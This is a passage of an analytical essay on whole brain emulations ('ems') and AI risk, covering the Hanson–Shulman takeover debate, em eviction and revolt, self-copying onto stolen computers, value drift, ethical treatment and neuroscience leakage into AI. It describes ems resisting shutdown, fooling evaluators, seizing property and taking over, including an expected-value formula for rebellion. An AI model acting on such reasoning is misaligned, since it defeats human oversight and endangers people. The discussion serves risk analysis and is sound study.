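Anyone who wants ems first would therefore have to delay AI as well as speed up brain research. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* finds most of the value of early investment in a narrow scenario, in which a worldwide moratorium delays AI until emulation is ready and ems then greatly reduce the danger. It considers both parts unlikely. Using a very simple calculation, it estimates the benefit of investing $100 million now at 0.3 basis points per billion dollars. If this refers to the chance of catastrophe, the $100 million would reduce that chance by about three in a million.

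A moratorium on AI lasting several decades might also reduce the need for ems. Ems are attractive largely because they could do a great deal of safety research in a short lead, and a long moratorium would already give biological researchers much more time.

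## Dangers that ems themselves would bring

The argument for developing ems before more powerful AI depends on how likely ems are to cause a catastrophe themselves. A bad scan or a cruel volunteer would make a catastrophe more likely, but even faithful copies of reasonably decent people could cause one. Decent people race their rivals, resist eviction and lose touch with those who live very differently, and other people would have much less time to respond when ems did these things.

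### Whether the first project could outrun everyone else

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether a single project's machine intelligence could suddenly shoot ahead of the rest of the world. They called this "foom", and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. In it, Hanson debated ems mainly with Shulman.

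In *Emulations Go Foom*, Hanson (2008) assumed that ems would arrive before any other machine intelligence. He expected dozens of groups to try to build one once a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars, and most of them to fail within a decade. Eventually one project would produce an em that was clearly sane and cooperative, and the news would bring its rivals enormous investment. Hanson couldn't imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, so he thought rivals could adopt the successful approach quickly. He doubted that the leader would be much more than a year ahead.

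The first em would probably cost too much to replace anyone at work. The leading developer would look for shortcuts, checking that each one left the em sane, and Hanson expected the cost to fall by several factors of ten before further savings became hard to find. Regulators and customers might then take months or years to accept ems, while information leaked to competitors. The winner might become extremely rich, and its country might dominate the world as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution. But Hanson didn't see how the winner could take over without a strong world government or a powerful cartel.

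Shulman replied the same day in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*. He mainly argued that the leading project could use ems to improve ems. Once running an em engineer costs less than hiring a human one, the project no longer needs to recruit people. It can train one em at high speed and copy it as many times as its computers allow.

Shulman described this with a small model. Let K be the project's knowledge, measured in years of research already done, and H the hardware it has. Let f(K) be the number of em researchers it can run on each unit of hardware, which rises as they learn to make ems more efficient. Then

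growth of K per year = H × f(K)

If f(K) is proportional to K, knowledge doubles at regular intervals. If f(K) rises faster than that, each doubling takes less time than the last, until the project reaches some limit that the model leaves out. In either case, the speed of research is proportional to H, so a project with ten times as much hardware does the same research in a tenth of the time.

Suppose 2,000 people worked for ten years to build the first em, a total of 20,000 years of research. If the project can then run 10,000 em researchers at human speed, they will do the same amount of research in two years. If it can run ten million, they will do it in about 17 hours. Shulman wrote that a tenfold increase in hardware would bring an "immediate explosion", but this overstates what his model implies, because the increase would only shorten the two years to about ten weeks. The model assumes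 that ten million researchers do a thousand times as much useful work as 10,000, but in practice many of them would duplicate one another's efforts or wait for test results.

The more computing power accumulates before the last scientific problem is solved, the larger the jump, because that computing power determines H on the first day. The economist James Miller, who joined the 2008 debate, imagined instead that hardware would be the last obstacle. In his scenario, the first em runs on computers worth billions of dollars and takes ten seconds to think what a person thinks in one. Everyone can then see cheaper ems coming years in advance, but he feared that governments would race to build them instead of taking care.

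If the last obstacle is instead a missing rule for how synapses change, Bostrom's hardware overhang grows while neuroscientists look for the rule. At the rates Sandberg and Bostrom found in 2008, a 20-year wait would multiply the number of ems a given budget could run by more than 1,000. Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) simulates different orders of progress, and according to a machine-generated abstract of the paper, "extreme overshoots in emulation capacity are possible".

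Hanson thought Shulman's argument rested on a basic economic confusion. If the leader uses an em for research, it can't rent that em out, so the real cost of the research is the lost rent. A rival could pay the same rent and do the same research. Miller added that a rival with good prospects could borrow whatever it needed. Shulman answered that the leader would be foolish to rent out its ems early, because its secret would leak and it would lose a monopoly worth far more than the rent. He also thought it absurd to expect a government to leave such a company alone rather than seize the technology and run ems on the nation's server farms.

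Hanson is right if there is already a market in ems, and Shulman is right if the leader can keep its method secret long enough. How long that is depends on how much computing power is available. In the example with 10,000 em researchers, a one-year lead would allow half as much research as the original project did, while ten million researchers could do 500 times as much as the project in that year. So a lead as long as Hanson estimates might be enough for a takeover if a great deal of computing power was already available.

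A takeover also requires ems willing to carry it out. Shulman imagined a state that scanned only loyal experts and kept their copies loyal by the same testing and restarting he later described for superorganisms. Hanson expected companies to choose people for their sanity and earning power, and doubted that the copies would stay united, asking, "Ever watch twins fight?" He compared ems to any other technology that lowers costs, and contrasted them with nuclear weapons, which are useful only for war. But technology that lowers costs can also win wars, and many countries that industrialised late lost to countries that had industrialised earlier. Shulman said he would prefer treaties backed by inspections to trusting whoever was ahead.

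### Eviction

Shulman's second argument covers the case where no project takes over and ems compete freely. In *"Evicting" Brain Emulations*, he imagines millions of copies of a programmer named Alice living in one of Google's server farms. A new programming language replaces the one she knows. Copies of Bob, who has learned the new language, can pay more for the computers, so Google is about to switch the Alices off. Shulman asks whether they would accept this. They are clever and numerous, and they could easily find allies because most other ems expect the same thing to happen to them soon.

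If nobody can make ems accept eviction, they will probably seize the property of whoever owns the computers, including biological humans who live on their investments. But methods of control that could make millions of ems accept eviction would also help a government or company take over the world with an obedient em population. Hanson's peaceful, competitive economy therefore seems to need ems who are obedient enough to die on request but whom nobody uses for conquest.

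Hanson replied in *When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap* that ordinary people in poor societies have accepted starvation, mass slavery and the killing of the old, mostly without totalitarian rule. He wrote that owners could avoid revolts by introducing new versions gradually, keeping apart copies that will become obsolete at the same time, and training each clan for several jobs so that it never loses all of them at once. They might also have to promise ems a retirement in slow virtual reality.

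The history is weak evidence because the people who accepted these things were often hungry, scattered and unarmed. The Alices would be healthy, in constant contact and expert in the computers their owners depended on.

Retirement is a better answer because it would be cheap. At the illustrative prices used earlier, slowing an em to a thousandth of human speed cuts the cost of its computing from $10 an hour to one cent, and storing its mind costs another cent. A retired Alice would experience less than nine hours a year, but she would be alive and could hope that someone would speed her up later. If most ems found that acceptable, nobody would need sinister methods to make them leave. However, Hanson also expects that societies that could do without such promises and still have few revolts would have a competitive advantage. The promise of retirement would be safest as a law that applied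 to every employer.

### Stolen computers

An em needs only a computer to live and work, so anyone who steals computing power can use it to run ems and gain their labour. The thief might be an em that copies itself onto the stolen machines, and the copies could then help steal more.

If each unauthorised copy takes over enough computing for an average of 1.1 new copies before somebody finds it and shuts it down, 100 copies will become almost 12,000 after 50 rounds. If the average is 0.9, hardly any will be left. A small change in the balance between attackers and defenders could therefore determine whether theft remains a nuisance or gets out of control.

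Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) reach a similar conclusion in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* They think ems would be comparatively safe if owners could enforce their property rights in computing power, but more likely to upset the balance of power between countries if computing power were easy to steal.

Whether researchers should publish their methods also depends on whether the computers that run ems can be kept secure. If they can, Eckersley and Sandberg think openness makes emulation safer. This makes sense, because a project can't get far ahead using software that everyone has. But if computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure, openness may be more dangerous, since anyone who could break into a data centre could use the published software to fill it with em workers. They tentatively favour open science and open-source software because they see some reason to think that computers can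 be secured. They made that judgement in 2014, and automated tools for finding security flaws could since have helped attackers or defenders.

They also compare different orders of research. Ems seem safer to them if developed sooner, because slower computers would make the change more gradual. With less confidence, they suggest scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, so that more people could be emulated at the start. If researchers had already scanned 10,000 people's brains when somebody found the last rule needed to emulate them, the first ems could be 10,000 different people. Otherwise they might all be copies of one person. However, computing power would also grow during the wait for that rule, which would make the change more sudden. A more varied first population might be worth that risk, but only if the project with the rule chose to run everyone.

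### Ems that improve themselves

Running an em faster or copying it doesn't change how its mind works, but ems would also have strong reasons to try to become cleverer. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky argued that anyone who could make emulations a thousand times more efficient without driving them insane could also upgrade them. Hanson answered that the first emulations would probably contain far more detail than they needed, so most of the savings would come from leaving out the excess. This is a good reply, because an engineer can learn that a detail doesn't matter without learning how to improve a mind.

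Ems might also improve themselves without understanding how the improvements work. A team could take one em's file, make 1,000 copies with small random changes to their connections, test them all and repeat the process with the cleverest. Hanson expects most random changes to do harm, because brains are complicated and nobody knows which parts are safe to alter. But brains can also be surprisingly robust. Some people live fairly normal lives after surgeons remove or disconnect half of the brain. The team can still make progress if only one altered copy in 1,000 is slightly better, because it can discard the rest.

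The method rewards intelligence and ignores everything else, so values can drift. Let σ be the typical size of the change that one alteration makes to an em's values. If changes in values have nothing to do with changes in intelligence, they partly cancel out, and after n rounds the typical drift is about

σ × √n

which is 10σ after 100 rounds. But perhaps the altered copies that care less about others also score slightly better, because they never stop to worry about the 999 who will be deleted. The best of 1,000 copies typically scores 3.2 standard deviations above the average. With a correlation of only 0.1 between intelligence and indifference, each round would push the values about 0.32σ in the same direction. After 100 rounds, the em would have become more indifferent by about 32σ. If each round took a month of experienced time, a team running 1,000 times faster than humans could finish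 all 100 in about three days.

Brain damage can impair a person's character but leave their intelligence largely intact. Neurologists have described patients with damage to the front of the brain who still scored well on intelligence tests but could no longer keep a job or behave responsibly towards their families. An emulation project that relied only on intelligence tests would miss this kind of damage.

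Shulman proposed that earlier versions of an em should test later ones for changes in their motives. But if each version approves only its immediate successor, the judges' motives change along with those of the ems they judge. Version 40 may see nothing wrong with version 41, although the original would have been horrified by both. The team can partly fix this by restarting the original from a saved state and having it judge every version. But cleverer ems could fool the original, as they could Bostrom's review panel, and some might have survived earlier rounds because they were good at passing tests.

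Competition would push ems to skip these checks. An em who loved her children and wanted to keep loving them would have good reason to go slowly if she had no rivals. But if another group were about to overtake hers, she might reasonably decide to accept a small risk to her character rather than leave her children at that group's mercy, and each further risk could seem just as reasonable.

### Slow people and fast people

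An em that keeps its human values may still treat slower people badly. The Europeans who conquered other continents had human values, and so did plantation owners. The usual reply is that law and mutual dependence have gradually restrained the powerful. A king needs peasants to tax, and a factory owner needs workers who can read. Hanson applies this argument to ems, writing that self-interest would discourage the rich and powerful from destroying others, as it always has.

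Shulman doubted that this would keep working. People trade with or tax a weaker group because its labour is worth more than it costs to keep its members alive. Once an em can do the same job for less than a person's food costs, biological humans lose this protection. He stressed that plenty of unselfish reasons to treat them well would remain, but thought that a ruling group might start with noble intentions and drift away from them over time, especially if it could divide the future's resources among its own members instead of sharing them with billions of others.

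Biological humans would still own property, and *Superintelligence 18* suggests that they would do quite well if they had some investments, kept most of what they owned and didn't multiply too fast. It also suggests that the risks to their property are not very large. Ems with savings would have a reason to oppose confiscation, because a law that let the majority take the shares of slow biological humans could be used next against slow retired ems.

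Humans would then be a small and very rich minority among poor and much faster workers. Shulman claims that most genocides of the last hundred years have involved robbing and murdering an unusually prosperous minority. Armenians and Jews arguably fit this description, but the victims in Darfur fit it badly. Humans could lose everything even if ems didn't hate them. If a trillion ems voted to share all wealth equally, each share might be enough to run an em but too little to feed a human.

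The law would protect humans less well against ems that ran a thousand times faster than the people enforcing it. A two-year lawsuit would last 2,000 years for an em, who could reorganise its business many times before the verdict. If a police officer took one minute to walk over and switch off a computer, the em inside would have almost 17 hours to prepare. Courts and police staffed by ems could still protect humans, but humans would have to trust those ems to care about people who seemed to them hardly to move.

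Ems would depend on humans for somewhat longer. Thinking fast doesn't make a power station easier to build, and ems would need people to repair generators and make chips until robots could do the work. During that period, humans could bargain for laws, and ems would have something to lose by breaking them. Once the robots could build more robots, humans would have to rely on the law and on the ems' goodwill. People have often kept promises to those who could no longer enforce them, so goodwill should count for something. But it has usually been strongest between people who can talk to each other, and conversation would be difficult if a human's sentence seemed to a fast em to last for hours.

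### Botched ems and forced labour

People could also do terrible things to ems. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, starts with animals, because researchers will probably emulate mice before humans. Nobody knows whether an emulated mouse could suffer. He proposes that if it is cruel to pinch a mouse's tail, people should treat it as cruel to pinch an emulated mouse's simulated tail. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* presents this as being better safe than sorry. The rule doesn't forbid all experiments, and some pain is easier to prevent in software, because a lab could block the pain signals without using a drug.

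The first human emulations might be worse off than the mice. Early versions would probably contain mistakes that left them confused, frightened or in pain, and some might be unable to report it. Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one* quotes the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's warning that the first conscious machines would experience their own defects and would have "no political lobby". Even if the person scanned had agreed to it, nobody could ask a damaged em for its consent before creating it.

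Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, describe how a well-meaning company might do all this in the name of safety. In their example, the company OpenMind builds Emma from the averaged brain scans of thousands of volunteers, so she isn't strictly an em. At first she is barely coherent. After several million years' worth of brain activity, her mind resembles that of someone dreaming or psychotic, and making her think clearly takes about another million years of trial and error.

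OpenMind then makes sure that Emma is safe. It tricks her into thinking she has escaped, offers her fake chances to copy herself or kill her enemies, and erases her memory and adjusts her brain whenever she chooses wrongly. Some of these adjustments make her anxious or afraid, again and again, until she stops having unwanted thoughts. Engineers also give her a strong aversion to reflecting on her own values. They find that she does paperwork best when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a nice holiday, so they keep returning her to that state. By the time she goes on general sale, she and her copies have spent about ten billion years in testing, or 125 million human lifetimes.

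Bradley and Saad use Emma's story to identify ten separate wrongs, among them deception, brainwashing and wrongful destruction. The story isn't a forecast, and they say that most real emulations might exist too briefly to suffer everything that happens to her. They conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating such minds, and that people should delay until they have solved these problems. Eckersley and Sandberg's preference for early emulation conflicts with this advice, because computers would keep improving during the delay. Waiting would be better for the first ems but might make their arrival more dangerous for everyone else.

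Someone who doesn't believe software can be conscious will think Emma's treatment does no harm. Econlib (2016) published an argument that a diary also contains claims about feelings, yet nothing written in a book could persuade anyone that the book was conscious. The same goes for video games, even though they respond to what players do. But a diary only preserves a person's words, while an em would reproduce the process that makes people say they are in pain. A reader of Caplan's post on slavery asked why ems should be perfect substitutes for human minds "but conveniently without that pesky consciousness". The question doesn't prove that ems would suffer, but it suggests that people who profit from ems should be suspicious of their own doubts about em consciousness, since those doubts serve their interests.

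### How mistreatment could make ems dangerous

A mistreated em would behave as a mistreated person would, whether or not it felt anything. Yudkowsky included "resentment of exploitation" among the ordinary human feelings ems would have. He found it hard to believe that ems who were faster, cleverer and far more numerous than biological humans would put up with being traded for more than a week (19 years for an em running at 1,000 times human speed).

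Even an em without resentment might rebel if it had little to lose. Let W be how much it values its present life, F the life it could have if a revolt succeeded, and D what it would have if the revolt failed. If p is the chance of success, a self-interested em gains by rebelling when

p × F + (1 − p) × D > W

Suppose that a successful rebellion is worth 100 to an em (F) and a failed one, which means deletion, is worth 0 (D). If the em's present life (W) is worth 50, it should rebel only if it has a better than even chance of success. If its owner plans to delete it tonight and its life is worth only 1, a 2% chance is enough. Wages, rights and a secure retirement raise W, so they protect people as well as ems. Harsher punishment can lower D, but it also gives ems another reason to want to get rid of their owners.

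An owner could try to avoid the problem by erasing the memory of every insult. This might work on the em that was insulted, but other ems could find the records, or guess from their own situation what had been done to their copies. Deceptive tests create a similar problem. They are useful because an em that knows it may be in a test has a reason to behave well. But once ems learn that their owners routinely stage false escapes and invent holidays, they have no reason to believe a genuine promise of retirement, which may be the easiest way to keep them peaceful.

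## Would the attempt to build ems produce other AI first?

A brain emulation project could stop partway, after researchers have learned a good deal about how brains work but before they can emulate anyone. Critics of emulation research think this is the most likely result, and they expect AI developers to use the knowledge long before the first em runs. The strength of their objection depends partly on how far brain emulation still has to go.

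### Maps and simulations in late 2026

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. These researchers record the activity of living brains, map the wiring of dead ones and try to simulate brains from the data. They have got much further with small animals than with large ones.

| | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Activity recorded at once | Best simulations |
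|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | All, in several individuals | About half the neurons | Crawling, without learning |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | All, in a female and a male | Tens of thousands of neurons | Feeding and grooming circuits |
| Young zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | About 80% of the brain | Eye movements, and turning to follow moving scenery |
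| Mouse | 70 million | About 0.2% of the brain | About 1% of the neurons | Pieces of cortex with partly guessed wiring |
| Human | 86 billion | About 0.00007% of the brain | Tiny areas in hospital patients | Brain-sized networks of simplified neurons |

The worm shows how little a wiring map can reveal by itself. Researchers published the first map of its wiring in 1986. A team later used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and watched which others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from what the wiring predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses. Forty years after the first map, the best simulated worm can crawl but can't learn, and it isn't a copy of any particular worm.

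For mammals, the main obstacle is scale. Tracing a neuron and checking the result cost about $16,500 for the original worm map and about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 per neuron, tracing a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* reports a similar estimate for the mouse. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and correcting the tracing by hand would cost another $7–21 billion.

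The largest human sample, a cubic millimetre of cortex, contains about 16,000 neurons, and people have fully checked the tracing of only 104. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* calculates that a whole brain would take about 300 billion hours at that project's rate of over 3.5 hours per neuron. That is a year's work for 150 million people. Tracing software is improving quickly, so the hours needed may well fall sharply. But software can't supply measurements that nobody has made, such as how a human synapse changes over several weeks.

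### The fly in the sandpit

In March 2026, the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fruit fly that walks around a sandpit, cleans its antennae and eats pieces of banana. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly."

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how the virtual fly works. When the fly touches sugar or gathers dust, the software activates the matching sensory neurons in a model of a fly's brain. The model runs for 15 milliseconds, then the software reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body and turns it into instructions to walk, turn, groom or eat. The body's movement changes what the fly senses, and the cycle repeats.

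The brain model dates from 2024. According to an article in the Russian science newspaper *Troitsky Variant*, its builders took from the map only which neurons connect and how many synapses they share. They gave every neuron the same firing threshold and electrical properties, because nobody can measure these cell by cell. They then used the model to predict which neurons would make a fly extend its proboscis. To test the predictions, they used light to switch on those neurons in living flies. Some predictions were right and others were wrong.

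The blog post *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* objects that the brain model produces very little of the behavior in the video. A separate program that can already move six legs does the walking. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, turn the brain's commands into steps, and Eon's model includes none of them. Someone could replace the brain model with a short script (groom if dusty, eat if there is sugar, otherwise walk) and get much the same video. The 2024 tests on living flies are therefore better evidence for the brain model than the video is.

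Even some of Eon's advisers were unhappy. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* quotes Ken Hayworth, who says he had advised the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Hanson, another adviser, reposted Hayworth's comment. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, called for careful definitions and agreed tests of success. Eon concedes that its fly largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger, that it chose the links between brain and body by hand, and that the fly doesn't prove wiring alone is enough.

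Researchers had already mapped the nerve cord, which Eon left out, and Zanichelli and colleagues list maps of it from 2024 and 2025. In September 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presented a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system by Google, the HHMI Janelia research campus and others. A later virtual fly might use the mapped nerve cord instead of the ready-made walking program.

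The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon next plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years. That goal is much harder to believe, because the Wellcome Trust's plan needed 20 electron microscopes running for about five years just to collect the images. Eon will have to find a far quicker method or settle for a mouse model without a complete map.

### Forecasts overtaken by AI

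The Blue Brain project set out in 2005 to build a digital rodent brain, but several of its goals proved harder than its founders expected. An estimate usually credited to Sandberg gives an even chance of ems by 2064. It predates the first map of an adult fly's brain and is now more useful as a record of what an informed person thought than as a forecast.

Among newer forecasts, Zanichelli and colleagues think it may be possible within the decade to capture all aspects of a small animal's brain, with fewer than a million neurons, for a few hundred million dollars. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says that simulating a human brain is "likely a few decades away". *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* forecasts AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, so it concludes that ems probably won't come first.

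De novo AI has started to do brain research. In October 2026, the San Francisco startup Exin let an AI agent inject a gene therapy into a mouse's brain, according to a December report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Exin then connected the mouse to Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 5 for three nights. The model chose what the mouse saw and heard, predicted its reaction, compared the prediction with the recordings and updated a "digital twin" of the animal. It ran 2,185 of these trials on the third night. Exin's chief executive says the predictions improved every night, though single reactions and new kinds of stimulus remain hard to predict. The data come from one mouse, and no peer-reviewed paper supports the results.

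A Stanford initiative plans something similar for people. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the team will train a model of the human brain on data that scientists plan to collect over five years, and that its usefulness and feasibility are in doubt. By Sandberg and Bostrom's definitions, a twin that learns to predict recordings is a simulation, not an emulation. Such projects suggest how research on copying brains could turn into research on training AI, because a trained model gives usable results much sooner.

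### The leakage objection

An AI developer who wants to use ideas from the brain needs much less information about it than someone building an em. A learning rule from one small patch of cortex might be enough to improve an AI system. Copying a person requires that rule, the rules for thousands of other cell types, a scan of that person's brain and an accurate model of its hormones.

Suppose that building an em requires solving ten independent problems, each with an even chance of being solved in the next 20 years. The chance that researchers solve all ten is 0.5^10, or about one in 1,000. If two of the solutions would each help AI developers, the chance that researchers find at least one of those two is 75%. The real problems aren't independent, and funders who saw nine solved would pay generously for the tenth. Still, an unfinished em project can easily be useful to AI developers.

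The worry that work on ems would produce other AI first goes back at least to a workshop connected with the 2011 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. According to later summaries, the participants thought there was an 85% chance that neuromorphic AI would arrive before brain emulation. They reasoned that emulation would require some understanding of the brain's parts, and that tinkering with those parts would be easier than rebuilding the whole brain. They leaned narrowly towards thinking that faster progress on emulation would make AI more dangerous.

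In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom also warned that a push for emulation might produce neuromorphic AI instead, which he feared could be less safe than either an em or an AI built on cleaner principles. Eth shares this fear and puts neuromorphic AI in the dip of the J-shaped graph.

Critics writing in 2026 go further and argue that emulation research is harmful by default. They accept that a finished em could be very valuable, but they think a project that solves between 5% and 95% of the problem does harm, and that most serious projects would end up in that range. They point to a company called Flourish, which they say has $500 million and a neuroscientist who hopes to discover the brain's "core algorithm". Such a company would welcome better scans or cell models from an emulation project.

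The critics consider several ways to keep the knowledge from spreading:

- A single closed project could keep all its results secret until it had a working em. But it would need many people for many years, and some would leave. Even the news that a method worked would help outsiders to rediscover it.
- Researchers could try to copy a brain without learning anything about it. With a scanner that recorded every atom this might make sense, but real projects need shortcuts, and they find shortcuts by studying small pieces. The tools for copying a whole brain could also copy a bit of cortex.
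- A project could leave out the slow rules by which synapses change. But the resulting emulation couldn't learn, and language models already do much of what such a mind could do.

At a 2019 workshop on emulation and AI safety, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, described another way a project could go wrong. He suggested that some very capable emulations may not be quite human, and that giving up part of an emulation's humanity might bring some advantage (Wiley 2019, *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*). A company with an almost complete em might then have little reason to finish it.

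### How much leakage would be too much

The earlier numerical example compared a 50% risk of catastrophe from AI built without ems with a total risk of 44% if ems came first. That comparison assumed the attempt would succeed. Now suppose that it ends in neuromorphic AI with probability q, and that neuromorphic AI carries a risk of 0.7. The attempt reduces the overall risk only if

0.7q + 0.44(1 − q) < 0.5

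which means that q must be below 0.06/0.26, or about 0.23. At the workshop's figure of 85%, the total risk would be 66%, so the attempt would be clearly worse than doing nothing.

The limit depends heavily on how much more dangerous neuromorphic AI is than other AI.

| Risk from neuromorphic AI | The attempt pays if q is below |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 55% | About 55% |
| 60% | About 38% |
| 70% | About 23% |
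| 90% | About 13% |

A risk estimate of 70% is harder to defend now that the alternative is a large trained network, which is also messy. Brain-like learning might still be more dangerous if it allowed an AI to learn much more from much less data, but nobody knows whether it would. Even if neuromorphic AI were no more dangerous than other AI, its early arrival would leave people less time to prepare.

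The example also leaves out what now looks like the most probable result, which is that ordinary AI arrives first whatever the brain researchers do. Let p be the probability that the attempt brings ems first, and q the probability that it brings neuromorphic AI first. In all other cases the risk stays at 0.5. The attempt then changes the total risk by

0.2q − 0.06p

The attempt helps only if p is more than three and a third times q. If each is 1%, the attempt adds 0.14 percentage points to the risk. This is much smaller than the increase from 50% to 66%, but lowering both probabilities doesn't make the attempt beneficial.

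### Scanning without understanding

Randal Koene, the founder of Carboncopies, raised the leakage problem at the 2019 workshop and discussed it with Sandberg. Wiley writes that they concluded emulation wouldn't necessarily help AI research very much. Wiley explains that emulation depends more on reproducing what individual neurons do than on discovering the brain's algorithms.

The critics answer that cell models are dangerous too, because a developer can use a learning rule without understanding why it works. If an emulation project found the rule by which cortical synapses change over several hours, an AI company could put it into a large artificial network and test whether it sped up learning. The worm experiment also counts against Koene and Sandberg. If signals don't follow the wiring even in an animal with 302 neurons, emulators will have to learn much about what the wiring doesn't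 show.

But a rule that works in a brain may not be much use outside one, because it may depend on hundreds of chemicals and cell types that an artificial network lacks. AI developers also already have learning methods that suit their computers. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who spoke at the same workshop, thought brain emulation was a terrible way to develop self-improving AI and preferred engineered systems.

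The fly maps give a small test of how leakage works in practice. *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that programmers have connected the openly published map of the male fly, which contains about 166,700 neurons, to the games *Doom* and *Minecraft*, made it park a car and let it trade Bitcoin. The critics are right that outsiders quickly pick up whatever brain researchers publish, but the results so far are mainly entertaining. A fly's wiring without its learning rules is also far from the knowledge the critics fear most, so these uses give little evidence about a project that has come close to copying a human.

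### Maps of what brains want

Byrnes expects maps of the brain's connections to reveal more about innate drives than about learning, so he thinks mapping helps safety more than it helps AI developers. Knowing how the brain produces compassion might help people build an AI that has it. He would start by mapping deep regions such as the hypothalamus.

The fly offers some support for this. Feeding and grooming are largely innate, and the 2024 model reproduced parts of both from the wiring, although it could not learn. Researchers could therefore use the map to learn something about what the animal is built to do before anyone could extract its learning rules. But the fly is only one insect, and a human's concern for strangers may be much harder to find in a wiring diagram than a fly's response to sugar.

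The critics partly accept Byrnes's argument. They agree that connectomics might do more good than harm if it is pursued without trying to work out the learning rules, but they object that copying a person requires those rules too. The same microscopes can also scan any brain region, and the best mammalian maps so far are of the cortex. Byrnes therefore gives a good reason to map the hypothalamus, but a much weaker one to try to build an em.

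### Whether the leak is too small to matter

Some people dismiss the objection because AI companies are advancing quickly without help from neuroscience. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* tries to put a number on this. It supposes that neuroscience accounts for 3% of progress in AI, and that a $100 million investment in emulation equals 7% of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience. The investment then brings AI forward by

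0.03 × 0.07 = 0.0021 years

or about 0.8 days. The post's low and high estimates are 0.2 and four days. Its author made these rough calculations with the help of a language model.

The figure of 3% comes partly from a list of major inventions in AI. Neuroscience directly inspired the artificial neural network in 1958 and, in 1989, the convolutional network, long the standard tool for recognising images. The author finds that neuroscience made no meaningful contribution to the transformer, the design behind modern language models, or to most other recent advances.

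The critics accept that AI has gained little from brain science. They attribute this to brain science's limited progress so far, and expect AI to gain much more from an emulation project that was near success. The post allows for a sudden breakthrough. If there is a 20% chance per decade of a discovery that advances AI by five years, neuroscience would speed up AI by about 10% on average, and a $100 million investment would bring AI forward by only about four days. But this assumes that, per dollar, emulation research is no more likely than typical neuroscience to make the discovery. If it were ten times as likely, the investment would bring AI forward by about 40 days.

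Even a leak that takes away less than a day of preparation for AI may do more harm than the investment does good. The same post estimates that $100 million would reduce the risk of catastrophe by about three in a million. If each lost year of preparation adds one percentage point to that risk, losing 0.8 days adds about 22 in a million, seven times the benefit. If a lost year adds only a tenth of a percentage point, the harm falls to about two in a million and the investment roughly breaks even. The speed of the AI companies makes the leak less important, but it also makes ems less likely to arrive in time to help.

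### Emulation during a halt

Ems might still arrive first if governments stopped the development of more powerful AI and kept it stopped. The critics themselves accept that a crash programme could make sense in some circumstances. Such a programme would depend on how long the halt lasted. If it has the same chance h of collapsing each month, and ems take T months to build, the halt lasts long enough with probability

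(1 − h)^T

Suppose building ems takes 20 years. For the halt to be more likely than not to last that long, its chance of collapse must be below 0.3% a month, or about 3.4% a year. If advanced AI tools cut the work to a year, the halt would have an even chance of lasting even if the risk were almost 6% a month.

The post's estimate of three in a million comes from a calculation of this kind. Its author thinks that $100 million spent now would bring ems forward by only about nine days, which raises the chance that they arrive before a halt collapses by perhaps 0.3%. The author gives a 1% chance to a world that both agrees on a halt and has a real use for ems, and supposes that ems arriving in time would cut the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points. Multiplying gives

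0.003 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000003

The 1% is the easiest of these guesses to dispute. If it were 20%, the benefit would be 60 in a million, enough to outweigh the leak in the example above.

A halt would also make leaks more dangerous. While AI companies are racing ahead, a discovery about the brain might bring powerful AI a few days closer. During a halt, the same discovery could let a secret project continue, especially if the halt worked by restricting computer chips and AI based on the brain's methods needed fewer of them. Governments that paid for emulation would have to guard the laboratories as closely as the chips.

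### Ems built with the help of AI

Advanced AI could instead come first, and people could use it to make ems. AI could trace neurons at almost no cost and choose better experiments, but it couldn't speed up all the physical work. Neurons grown in a dish take one to three months to mature. Preparing a brain chemically takes several weeks, and a sensible team would practise on mice first, because scanning destroys the brain and a mistake would be permanent. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that the work would take at least about six months if everything worked the first time, and probably more than a year. Scanning one human brain in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes.

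The first ems might also be much slower than Hanson expects. The post assumes a detailed model that updates its neurons 10,000 times per experienced second, on about 20,000 high-end AI chips. The chips need about 11 millionths of a second to compute each update. Running an em at five times human speed allows 20 millionths per update, which leaves some time to exchange signals, but ten times human speed allows only 10, which is too few. At five times human speed, a four-year lead would give the ems 20 experienced years to work on safety, not 4,000. Better hardware or a simpler model could raise the speed limit, but nobody has shown that a simpler model would stay faithful to the person.

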